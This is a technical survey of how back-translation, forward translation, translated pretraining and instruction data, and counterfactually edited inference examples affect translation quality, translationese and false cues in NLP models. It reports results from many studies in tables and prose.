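A tag helps only if it marks a difference that matters. Caswell and colleagues tried a separate tag for each year of the news text and gained nothing over a single tag. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system for some 200 languages, reports that separate tags for different kinds of synthetic data can improve on a single one. A badly chosen tag does harm. Riley and colleagues tagged real English–French pairs by length ratio, as a crude sign of translationese. Using the tag as intended lowered BLEU by 3.4 points on natural input and 8.3 on translated input.

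### Sampling and variety

Sampling produces varied sentences without scrambling them, so variety may still matter there even if noise works mainly as a marker. In *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022) compared back-translations generated by beam search, pure sampling and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words that together make up 95% of the probability. They tested English paired with Turkish (about 200,000 real sentence pairs) and with Icelandic (4 million). Each method translated the same 3 million sentences three times.

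Nucleus sampling nearly always gave the best final system. Averaged over the four translation directions, it improved on training with real pairs alone by 2.9 BLEU and 7.8 COMET points, compared with 2.2 BLEU and 2.6 COMET points for a single beam-search translation of each sentence. Both kinds of sampling also often beat beam-search translations of 9 million different sentences, so several varied translations of the same sentence can help more than translations of new ones.

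Too much variety reduces the benefit. In the English translated from Icelandic, beam search produced about 0.4 million distinct words, nucleus sampling 5.6 million and pure sampling 12 million, many of them invented. Burchell and colleagues think pure sampling does slightly worse because its sentences more often stray from the meaning of the original.

All their systems gained more on translated input than on natural input, but the gap was smallest with nucleus sampling. They suggest that varied sources make it harder for the model to overfit to machine output. None of these experiments combined sampling with tags, so they don't show whether sampling works through variety or by making synthetic sentences easier to recognise.

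### Original language and the order of training

Real pairs can also be target-original, and Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to them. They sorted the pairs by estimated original language and tried two methods. In the first, they tagged the target-original pairs. In the second, they trained the model on all the pairs and then fine-tuned it on the source-original pairs alone, keeping the total amount of training the same. On natural input, the average score over six translation directions rose from 33.5 to 34.3 with tags and to 34.4 with fine-tuning.

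For translation into English, they combined fine-tuning with back-translation.

| Training data | Chinese | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 28.4 | 20.9 | 41.4 |
| Real pairs, then fine-tuning | 29.7 | 21.8 | 42.2 |
| With back-translations | 28.9 | 21.2 | 38.1 |
| With tagged back-translations | 29.4 | 21.2 | 41.5 |
| With back-translations, then fine-tuning | 30.4 | 22.1 | 42.3 |
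| With tagged back-translations, then fine-tuning | 30.6 | 22.2 | 42.7 |

For German, fine-tuning turned a 3.3-point loss into a 0.9-point gain without any tags on the back-translations, so the damage is evidently reversible. In a fine-tuned system, adding the tags gains only another 0.1 to 0.4 points.

It is less clear how much of the recovery depends on the original language of the fine-tuning data, since Wang and colleagues did not compare their results with fine-tuning on all the real pairs. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) describes a method that ignores original language and trains first on synthetic pairs, then on real ones. The method scored higher than tagging for both English–Vietnamese and English–German.

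The style of the references probably explains part of these gains. Wang and colleagues found that noun translation accuracy also improved, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points between English and Chinese. The method needs two large language models just to sort the data, whereas a developer already knows which pairs are back-translations.

### Adding forward translation

Forward translation adds natural sentences on the source side, which back-translation lacks. Wei and colleagues added forward translations of 24 million English sentences to their English-to-German system trained with untagged beam-search back-translations. On natural input, COMET rose from 28.0 to 54.7 and BLEU from 28.5 to 37.6. Forward translation without back-translation reached 52.4 COMET and 36.4 BLEU, so combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

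Assuming half the real pairs were source-original, adding the forward translations raised the share of natural source sentences from about 1% to 10%. The share was similar, at 9%, in Marie and colleagues' English-to-German experiment, where the untagged system lost 3.9 points. The number of natural sentences may matter more than their share, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

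Tags don't help with forward translation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, forward translation raised the average score for translation out of English by 1.1 points without tags and by only 0.5 with them. Caswell and colleagues also found no benefit from tags. This makes sense because a tag makes the model less likely to apply what it learned from the synthetic pairs to ordinary input, and forward-translated pairs have the same kind of source sentence as ordinary input.

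Forward translation has a drawback that these scores may not reflect. Its target sentences are machine translations, and raters in Bogoychev and Sennrich's study judged the output of a system trained on them to be the least fluent. Wei and colleagues did not collect human ratings of the combined system.

One variant of back-translation needs no new text. In *Data Diversification*, Nguyen, Joty and colleagues (2019) trained three models in each direction on 4.5 million English–German pairs, then used the models to translate both sides of those pairs. After removing duplicates, they trained a final model on the resulting 27 million pairs. BLEU rose by 2.1 points on natural input and by 1.9 on translated input.

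If half the original pairs were source-original, about 29% of the sources in the enlarged set were natural (before duplicates were removed), and the topics did not change. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method avoids the problem with natural input. But their result doesn't show that the back-translated part helped on natural input, because they tested the two parts separately only on a different dataset, which they didn't split by original language. On that dataset, forward translations helped slightly more than back-translations. The method also takes about seven times as much computation to train.

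### Rewriting the synthetic source sentences

Wei and colleagues tried to remove the difference in style itself, by making the machine-written source sentences read more like natural text. No collection pairs machine-written sentences with natural versions of them, so they made one. For English to German, their cascaded method goes like this:

1. Train a translation model in each direction on the real pairs.
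2. Translate 24 million natural English sentences into German and back into English.
3. Train a style-transfer model that takes the round-trip sentence as input and produces the original natural sentence.
4. Back-translate the German monolingual text as usual, then run the resulting English through the style-transfer model.
5. Pair the rewritten English with the natural German and train the final system.

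The next table gives average COMET scores for the 2014 to 2018 test sets. Without synthetic data, the system scored 50.1 on natural input and 59.7 on translated input.

| Back-translated data | Natural input | Natural input, with style transfer | Translated input | Translated input, with style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 28.0 | 51.6 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| Beam search with noise | 53.4 | 57.1 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
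| Sampling | 54.5 | 55.9 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| Beam search plus forward translation | 54.7 | 55.4 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Beam search with tags | 56.0 | 57.2 | 67.6 | 67.6 |

Style transfer recovers most of the loss from plain beam search, but a one-token tag recovers more. The tag alone recovers 28.0 of the 29.2 points between plain beam search and the best system in the table. Adding style transfer to the tag gains another 1.2 points on natural input and none on translated input, and it requires an extra model and a second pass over 226 million sentences.

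The extra step of style transfer helps more where data is scarce. For English to Romanian, tags raised COMET on natural input from 38.9 to 45.8, and style transfer raised it further to 49.8. The 49.8 came from a style-transfer model built for English–German; the one built from the smaller Romanian data reached only 46.5. For Chinese to English, where plain beam search did no harm, style transfer added 1.2 points without tags, and human raters saw almost no difference (adequacy rose from 3.98 to 4.03 out of 5).

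Style transfer may not work by making the text more natural. A classifier labelled 5.5% of the English back-translations as natural before rewriting and 20.1% afterwards, compared with 85.7% of real natural English. A second method, which trained the back-translation model to produce more natural text directly, reached 25.2% but led to a much worse final system, which scored 42.2 COMET on natural input. The rewriting didn't correct translation errors either. Three professional annotators compared 300 sentences before and after rewriting. They judged most pairs equal, but each preferred the unrewritten version roughly two to three times as often as the rewritten one.

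### What tagging implies about the cause

Tagging the synthetic pairs removes most of the loss, even though it leaves their text and their share of the training data unchanged. The model must therefore still be learning from the real pairs how to translate natural input. Without a tag, it also applies what it has learned from the synthetic pairs to that input. The drop after tagging natural test sentences and the recovery after fine-tuning both support this explanation.

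The tag marks machine-made wording, the target language's topics and the direction of translation all at once, so the success of tagging doesn't show what the model learns from the synthetic pairs that makes its translations worse. Word-by-word translation and copying are plausible candidates. The regularity of beam search probably matters too, because sampling avoids the loss in COMET without any tag.

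It is also unclear why a model needs the tag, since Bogoychev and Sennrich's model could label the original language of most of its synthetic training pairs without one on the source side. Perhaps the signals it used are too unreliable in new text, where it was less accurate. The model may treat a plainly written natural sentence as a back-translation, whereas a tag never appears on ordinary input. But that wouldn't explain why the tag protects less well when the synthetic data grows to 150 million sentences.

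Some of the recovery in BLEU may reflect a change in style rather than quality. Given natural input without a tag, a tagged system should write like the human translators of its real pairs, whose wording is closer to that of the references. Riley and colleagues trained an English-to-French system with tagged back-translations, and it scored 40.8 BLEU on natural input without the tag and 38.4 with it. In an earlier test without back-translation, readers had preferred the lower-scoring, more natural setting. For English to German, COMET scores suggest that tags do restore quality when the back-translations come from beam search. For English to French, where the losses were largest, the only evidence is BLEU. None of these studies included a human comparison of tagged and untagged systems, so tagging may also remove some of the fluency that raters liked in back-translation.

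## Translated and generated text in the training of language models

The experiments described so far used dedicated translation systems, but general language models now do much of this work. They first learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text (pretraining), then train on examples of the tasks they should perform (fine-tuning). Pretraining needs no source sentences, so a language model can learn from monolingual text without back-translation.

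Language models are still trained on translated text, but often as the target output rather than the input. Developers translate documents and instructions into languages that have few of their own, and the model learns to write like the translations.

### Back-translation in systems of 2025 and 2026

For its translation models, *Tower+* (2025) continued the pretraining of an existing model on a mixture of about two-thirds monolingual text and one-third parallel data. It filtered most of the parallel data with CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation.

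Google's Translate research team used forward translation to train the models in *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). For each language pair, the team sampled a million source passages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, translate each one twice, once with default decoding and once with random sampling. The team kept the passages where the sampled translation improved most on the default one, generated 128 translations of each, and used an automatic quality score to pick the best. This gave up to 10,000 examples per language pair. A later training stage rewarded translations that scored highly on several automatic measures, one of which penalised phrases that a native speaker would not use.

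Professional translators then marked errors in translations for ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model did better than the model it started from in seven pairs, about the same in the two with German as the target, and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names. The evaluation measures the effect of the whole training process, so it doesn't show what the synthetic data contributed.

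Other developers put in the extra effort at translation time. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes generating a pool of candidate translations for each passage and having language models choose between them in pairs.

Back-translation is still used mainly where parallel data is scarce. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) covers 1,600 languages. It describes machine-translating monolingual text, estimating the quality of the resulting pairs, and mixing them with real data in continued pretraining.

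Filtering by estimated quality has become routine. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning first on about 3 million filtered pairs and then on 268,000 that passed a stricter selection, with human experts checking pairs whose automatic scores were inconsistent. But a filter can fail for a language it wasn't trained on. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) used Gemini to translate 25,000 English sentences into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. A standard filter that compares meaning across languages gave some pairs scores as low as 0.04, although manual inspection found the translations acceptable. The researchers kept them all. They call this data back-translation, but for a system translating into Kokborok it is forward translation, because the machine wrote the target side.

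### Which side the machine writes

Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, compared several ways of using the same monolingual text. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 1,000 parallel pairs, and 40,000 sentences each of English and a second language, either Odia (spoken in eastern India) or Swahili. In their version of back-translation, a single model translates in both directions and generates its own synthetic sources as it trains. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a newer member of the COMET family, on the Flores test set, whose sentences were first written in English.

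| Training data and method | English to Odia | Odia to English | English to Swahili | Swahili to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 parallel pairs | 30.6 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 parallel pairs | 37.9 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 58.5 |
| Continued pretraining, then 1,000 pairs | 37.2 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 63.9 |
| Back-translation by sampling, with 1,000 pairs | 39.0 | 38.9 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Back-translation by beam search, with 1,000 pairs | 44.4 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

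Back-translation improved scores on the natural English input by 8 to 21 points, so the loss found in large dedicated systems did not appear. This fits the earlier pattern in which weak starting models gain on both kinds of input. Beam search also worked better than sampling, as in earlier experiments with very little parallel data.

Forward translation failed completely in this setting. After the model trained for three rounds on its own translations into Odia, 99% of its output contained no Odia script. It had not trained on the 1,000 parallel pairs, so the fair comparison is with back-translation that also used none. On a separate English-to-Odia test set, the untrained model scored 7.2 on a measure of overlapping characters and words. Forward translation lowered the score to 0.5, while back-translation raised it to 19.4. Learning to write from human-written text matters a great deal when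 a model translates badly.

Three annotators also ranked translations of 110 English sentences into Odia and 110 into Sanskrit. They put the system with sampled back-translations slightly ahead of one trained on ten times as many parallel pairs, with average ranks of 1.70 against 1.84 for Odia and 1.79 against 1.94 for Sanskrit. Bathla and colleagues did not have people rate the closer competitor, the system with continued pretraining.

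### Literal translations and where they come from

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often translate unnaturally, even though they are trained on far more natural text than any dedicated translation system. The researchers had five models translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The documents came from news, discussion forums and other sources. Three expert translators marked every passage that was too literal, and the researchers counted a translation as showing significant translationese if the marked passages made up more than 20% of it.

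By that measure, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones did. GPT-4's figures were 43% and 50%. Asking GPT-4 for a natural style lowered the Chinese figure to 35% but raised the English one to 53%. Having it translate and then polish its own translation lowered both figures, to 25% and 42%. The model could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

Li and colleagues suspected the fine-tuning data. They had the same experts examine 500 pairs from a widely used fine-tuning set, made largely of old WMT test sets. The experts' results put 40% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34% of the German–English pairs above the 20% threshold. To test whether this affects the output, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on three versions of the data: the original references, new translations by GPT-4, and the original references polished by GPT-4. The table gives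 results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The experts ranked the three systems' translations for naturalness, and lower ranks are better.

| Target side of the training pairs | Rank, English to Chinese | Rank, German to English | Perplexity, English to Chinese | Perplexity, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 2.3 | 2.3 | 103.3 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4 translations | 2.2 | 2.0 | 104.9 | 88.1 |
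| References polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 90.0 | 72.7 |

Training on GPT-4's own translations brought little improvement, so the gain came from having GPT-4 polish the references, not just from having it write the targets. Polishing also raised estimated accuracy by 1.8 points for Chinese and 0.5 for English compared with the original references. A simpler remedy, removing the 20% of training pairs with the least natural targets, also improved naturalness and estimated accuracy.

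This is good evidence that literal references make a model more literal. It doesn't rule out other sources of literalness, such as translated text in pretraining, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Newer models are better but still sometimes translate too literally. For *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, annotators collected 600 film-subtitle sentences that an older dedicated translation system had translated unnaturally, and wrote idiomatic alternatives. GPT-5's translation was as good as the human alternative in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The sentences were chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often GPT-5 is too literal in general.

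The same dataset shows that the source text pushes models toward literal wording. The researchers measured whether 16 smaller models assigned a higher probability to the human Swedish version or to the older system's. Without the English sentence in the prompt, the models gave the human version the higher probability in 46% to 58% of cases. Including the English sentence lowered that share for every model, to between 32% and 49%. Adding earlier lines of dialogue partly reversed the drop.

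### Translated text where native text is scarce

Developers now produce translated pretraining text on a very large scale. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translated 155 million documents to build a collection of about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 36 languages. The larger of its two pipelines used about 3.1 million graphics-processor hours. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used one model to translate English text into twelve Indian languages, score each translation from 0 to 100 and rewrite some of the failures. It kept translations scoring at least 75, and warns that a model may favour its own translations when judging them.

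Whether this helps depends on what the developer would otherwise train on. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* directly compares models trained on translated text with models trained on natural English. Jenny Kunz, a researcher at Linköping University, trained the models, which have 125 million parameters, and used a Google model's English translations from 24 languages as the translated text. Developers have plenty of natural English text, but English is useful for this comparison because it has good tests. One test measures how often a model assigns higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 50%. The ranges below cover the 19 source languages with enough text for both sizes.

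| Training text | Perplexity, textbooks | Perplexity, web text | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural English, 100 MB | 19.1 | 29.1 | 67.1% |
| Translated English, 100 MB | 20.1–23.2 | 38.2–49.0 | 63.4–67.7% |
| Natural English, 1 GB | 12.7 | 15.3 | 75.4% |
| Translated English, 1 GB | 14.2–16.1 | 21.0–26.0 | 69.0–74.4% |

With equal amounts of training text, models trained on natural text were clearly better on perplexity and, with 1 GB, on grammar too. The gap on web text is probably exaggerated, since the natural training text came from the same collection as the test text. But all 19 models trained on 1 GB of translated text beat the model trained on 100 MB of natural text on every measure in the table.

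According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Meet Doshi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding text translated from English helped models for Indian languages. But models trained on text they translated into English did worse on grammar than models trained on natural English.

The benefit may be smaller for the languages that need it most. Machines translate into English better than into most other languages, and translation quality was the best predictor of perplexity in Kunz's experiments. With 1 GB of text, the correlation between the two was −0.86 on the Flores texts. The similarity of the source language's syntax to English predicted grammar, with a correlation of 0.61, but translation quality did not. Translated text also keeps the subject matter of its source, so a model trained on translated English news may learn little about local affairs.

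### Swedish models and translated instructions

Instruction data, the examples of requests and good answers used to turn a language model into an assistant, is even scarcer than ordinary text in most languages, so developers often translate English examples. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) tested three Swedish models before and after fine-tuning on such translated data. Two had 135 million parameters, one trained only on Swedish and the other on English and then Swedish. The third was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that AI Sweden, a national research centre, had trained further on Scandinavian text.

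Each test item contrasts two sentences, and the score is the share of items where the model assigns the better one a higher probability. For instance, one item in the translationese test pairs the literal *Låt oss ta en titt* ("Let us take a look") with the idiomatic *Kom så kollar vi*. The main version of this test uses only pairs of equal length in which the idiomatic sentence is clearly better.

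| Test | Small, Swedish only: before | After | Small, English then Swedish: before | After | 8 billion parameters: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic over translationese | 58.2 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 50.0 | 82.1 | 59.7 |
| Correct wording of idioms | 63.2 | 48.5 | 81.8 | 68.4 | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Word choice | 77.2 | 72.6 | 85.6 | 80.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Intact over scrambled or incomplete sentences | 90.0 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

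The large model's grammar hardly changed, but its ability to tell idiomatic Swedish from translationese fell most of the way to chance. The losses came early in fine-tuning, so using fewer translated examples might not prevent them. The translations were not obviously poor. For the small models, Kunz had asked the translating model for natural, idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

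The translation may not be responsible for the whole drop, because Kunz had no comparison model fine-tuned on instructions first written in Swedish. Instruction tuning might itself lower the score, since instruction data tends to be formal and many idiomatic phrases belong to speech. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* supports this possibility. On a nearly identical test, Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters also scored about 11 points lower after instruction tuning, although nothing suggests that their tuning data consisted mainly of Swedish translations. AI Sweden's model fell by 22 points on that test. On the subtitle sentences, it fell by only 4 points, while both Gemma models improved slightly. The drop is therefore real for some kinds of phrasing, but its size depends heavily on the test.

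Kunz suggests a lower learning rate, or mixing natural Swedish back in during fine-tuning, but did not try either. Mixing in natural text would resemble the fine-tuning on source-original pairs that undid the damage from back-translation.

### Translationese without a source text

Models that learn from translated text may write translationese even when they aren't asked to translate. Valentini and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) continue European Parliament speeches in English, German, Spanish and Greek, and write Wikipedia-style passages in Pashto. They then applied classifiers trained only on native writing and human translations to the generated text.

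The German classifier labelled 60% of Gemini's texts and 38% of Llama's as translated, and the Spanish figures were 57% and 35%. Some of this could be a general machine style that resembles translation, so the English texts serve as a control. With classifiers trained on speeches by confirmed native speakers, the models' English showed little or no translationese, and the share of German texts labelled as translated was 18 to 26 percentage points higher.

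Readers may notice little of the resemblance between generated and translated text. In a small check with 60 sentences per language, the German annotator labelled none of Gemini's German sentences as translated. The models mostly avoided conspicuous words such as *äußerst*. They used common words such as *auch* about as often as translators do, but a shift in the frequency of a common word is harder to spot.

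More translated training data could explain the models' translationese, including the surprising result that Greek and Pashto, which have less text of any kind, showed less of it than German and Spanish. But the models may instead work partly in English internally, whatever language they write in. Valentini and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they did not compare models trained with and without translated text.

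### Tags and filters for text on the output side

Back-translation and translated training text both help most where real data is scarce. But translated documents and answers affect how a model writes rather than which inputs it handles badly, so their drawbacks are more like those of forward translation.

Tags could still help, but they would have to control the output, as Riley and colleagues' tag for natural French did. A developer could mark translated documents during training and leave the mark out when using the model. The information needed for this often exists already. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) records which source document each translation came from, though it describes this as a way to audit the data.

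Quality filters are less suited to the problem, because an accurate translation can be as literal as a bad one. The separate measure of translationese by Liu and colleagues might fill the gap. They fine-tuned one small language model on literal translations and another on idiomatic ones, and scored a translation $y$ of a source text $x$ by

$$\text{T-index} = \log P_{\text{literal}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{idiomatic}}(y \mid x)$$

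A high index value means that the wording is more typical of the literal translations. Trained on English-to-Chinese translations of a single novel, the index separated literal from idiomatic versions of the same novel with 96% accuracy. For English to German, the accuracy was 79%. The index correlated at 0.42 with expert ratings of real machine translations, which may be enough to remove the worst examples from a large collection but not to judge a single sentence.

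## Edited text examples that strengthen a false cue

Counterfactually augmented data consists of training examples that people have edited just enough to change the correct label. Its purpose is to remove false cues, so it is a clearer case of a remedy backfiring than back-translation is. In the best-studied case, adding such examples made a known false cue stronger.

### The negation cue

The case comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral) given the premise. For SNLI, a standard dataset of 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each photo caption they read.

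A quick way to write a contradiction is to add a negation. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", which a crowd worker contradicted with "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Because many workers did the same, words such as "no" and "nobody" predict contradiction in the SNLI dataset. The cue is false because a negated sentence can also follow from the caption, as "The woman is not alone" does.

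Such cues, along with the workers' other habits, make it possible to predict many labels without the premise. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

### Editing examples to remove false cues

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started with about 1,700 SNLI pairs. Crowd workers edited each hypothesis, and separately each premise, to fit each of the two other labels. They were asked to make only a few changes. Including the originals, this produced about 8,300 pairs.

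The words that workers leave unchanged now occur with more than one label, so only the edited words should predict the label. The researchers treated film reviews in the same way. A linear classifier had learned that "horror" was a sign of a negative review, but an edited horror review keeps the word and has the opposite label, so the word predicts nothing in the combined data.

In the first tests on reviews, with the same number of training examples, replacing half the original reviews with edited ones raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and three outside test sets, models trained with the edited data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

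The evidence for inference was narrower. Training BERT on the edited set instead of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs raised its accuracy on edited test pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% but lowered it on ordinary test pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. The accuracy of a model that saw only hypotheses fell from 60.2% to 44.0% on the ordinary test pairs, so the edits had weakened some false cues. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing procedure as the training pairs, and Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on inference data from other sources.

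### Results on other inference data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but with more pretraining, on the 8,300 edited and original pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 starting pairs alone. They tested each version on MNLI, a similar dataset with premises from ten kinds of text.

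Adding the edited pairs gave better results than using the starting pairs alone, but no better than adding the same number of ordinary pairs. An edited pair repeats most of its original, so the edited set had less variety, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. If editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to edit.

One test adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer. The model trained on edited data did worse on this test than the same model trained only on the original pairs, so the edits amplified the bias.

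Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found the same effect when they compared training on edited data with training on an equal number of ordinary pairs. With edited data, accuracy was 49.6% instead of 57.5% on the test with the added phrase, and 55.7% instead of 63.3% on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but isn't a contradiction. Some of this may be a general weakness, because RoBERTa trained on edited data also scored 3.8 points lower on MNLI as a whole. However, contradictions also made up a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word in the edited data than in the starting pairs.

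The hypothesis edits could have caused that increase. "No" was among the ten words that workers inserted most often when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction, but it was not in the top ten for either of the other labels. The premise edits cannot have caused the increase, since they pair each original hypothesis with all three labels.

For example, "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from the bamboo seller's caption. A worker could make it a contradiction by writing "There are no people on a loading dock". The edit is correct and minimal, but because the rest of the sentence is unchanged, a model that compares the two hypotheses learns that "no" makes a contradiction. When many workers choose the same edit, the model learns this as a general rule.

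Joshi and He found a similar change in a second false cue, the number of words the two sentences share. Among pairs in which the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, the proportion of entailments rose. It is unclear whether this affected RoBERTa, because the model scored below 10% on the test for this cue with either kind of training data.

### A linear model of incomplete edits

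Joshi and He also used a simple mathematical model to show how editing can make a classifier ignore valid features, meaning those that predict the label everywhere. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has valid features $x_v$ and a false cue $x_f$, and both depend on the label:

$$x_v \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_v, I), \qquad x_f \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_f, I), \qquad \|\mu_v\| = \|\mu_f\| = 1$$

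A linear model trained on this data by least squares gives the two equal weight, $\mu_v/3$ and $\mu_f/3$. The ideal model has weights $\mu_v/2$ and 0, so the cue does not affect its predictions.

An edit flips the label and shifts the valid features by $-2y\mu_v$, to the other class's side, but leaves the cue unchanged. With one edited example for every original, the cue no longer predicts the label, and training produces the ideal model.

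This works only if the edits change all the valid features. Any that stay in place while the label flips look just as irrelevant as the false cue, so the model gives them no weight either. Let $m$ be the share of $\|\mu_v\|^2$ that belongs to the edited features, and let the error be the average squared difference from the ideal model's output on test data where the cue is pure noise. Without edits, the error is 1/6. With edits, it is

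$$\text{error} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

which is larger than 1/6 whenever $m$ is below one half. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77, but one step of their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited features, which exists because both depend on the label. The corrected threshold makes harm less likely than they suggest, but the conclusion stands that editing too few of the valid features is worse than editing none.

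This version doesn't explain the negation result, because the false cue always loses influence in it. The cue can gain influence only if the edits move it too. If the cue is a single number and each edit moves it a distance $d$ towards the new label's side, its covariance with the label is $d/2$ in the combined data, compared with $\mu_f$ in the original data. The edits therefore strengthen the cue when $d$ is greater than $2\mu_f$, the gap between the two classes' average cue values.

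Edited examples can easily strengthen a cue that separates the classes only slightly on average. Negation is such a cue in SNLI, because even the most predictive negation words are infrequent. Only about 3% of the edited examples that Joshi and He classified involved changing a negation, yet the cue still grew stronger.

### Accuracy by type of edit

To test the prediction about neglected features, Joshi and He sorted the edits into six types. Replaced phrases, replaced words and insertions made up 84% of them. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

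| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Replaced phrases | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| With insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on edits that replace words or insert text improved performance on the same type of edit but reduced it on almost every other type. For instance, if "eating" changes to "drinking" in many training pairs, a model might learn to rely on the verb. It would then miss a contradiction that depends on "two children" becoming "three children". Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because that type is broad enough to include many of the others.

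The size of the harm depends on the sample. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on replaced words beat the baseline on all six types. Training on insertions still scored 1 to 9 points below the baseline on four of them. The largest drop was on negation, where the test set had only 80 examples.

The harm also mostly disappeared when edits were a small part of a larger training set. When 10% of 7,000 training pairs were edits of one type, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points on any type and rose by 1.5 to 2 points over all types together. The ordinary pairs evidently kept the model from relying too much on one kind of change.

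People do edit words that matter. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports that a classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by about 29 points when the words people had identified as deciding a film review's label were replaced with random ones, and rose by 1.5 points when the other words were replaced. It is an open question how many of the relevant words the edits reach. Joshi and He found that edits helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, ordinary pairs kept adding new kinds of evidence, while further edits mostly repeated the same few changes.

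### More varied edits and language models as editors

One response is to make the edits more varied. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edits. They suggested having a language model propose diverse edits for people to label. *DISCO* (2022) automates both steps, using a large language model to write the edits and an inference classifier to filter them. Training on this data improved results on seven robustness tests by an average of 6%. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal.

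Language models can have the same habits as crowd workers. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open models from 2024 and 2025 edit inference pairs in six languages. The models often just added "not", which frequently left the correct label unchanged.

Adding the English edits to the training data of a multilingual BERT raised its accuracy on ordinary English pairs from 68.7% to between 69.9% and 71.7%. On pairs that people had edited, accuracy fell from 38% to 26% with one editing model and 34% with the other two. These scores are all even numbers, which suggests the test had only about 50 pairs, so the smaller drops may each be a difference of two pairs. On a topic-classification task, accuracy on the same kind of test rose from 68% to between 82% and 86%. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the added "not"s strengthened the negation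 cue.

A developer who knows the cue can target it with edits. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched SNLI for phrases that predict the label, such as "nobody is", which appeared only in hypotheses labeled as contradictions. GPT-5-mini edited only the premises of pairs containing these phrases, and two language models had to approve each edit. Because the hypothesis stays the same, the model cannot add another "no" to it. In the resulting validation set, "nobody is" appears equally often with contradiction and entailment.

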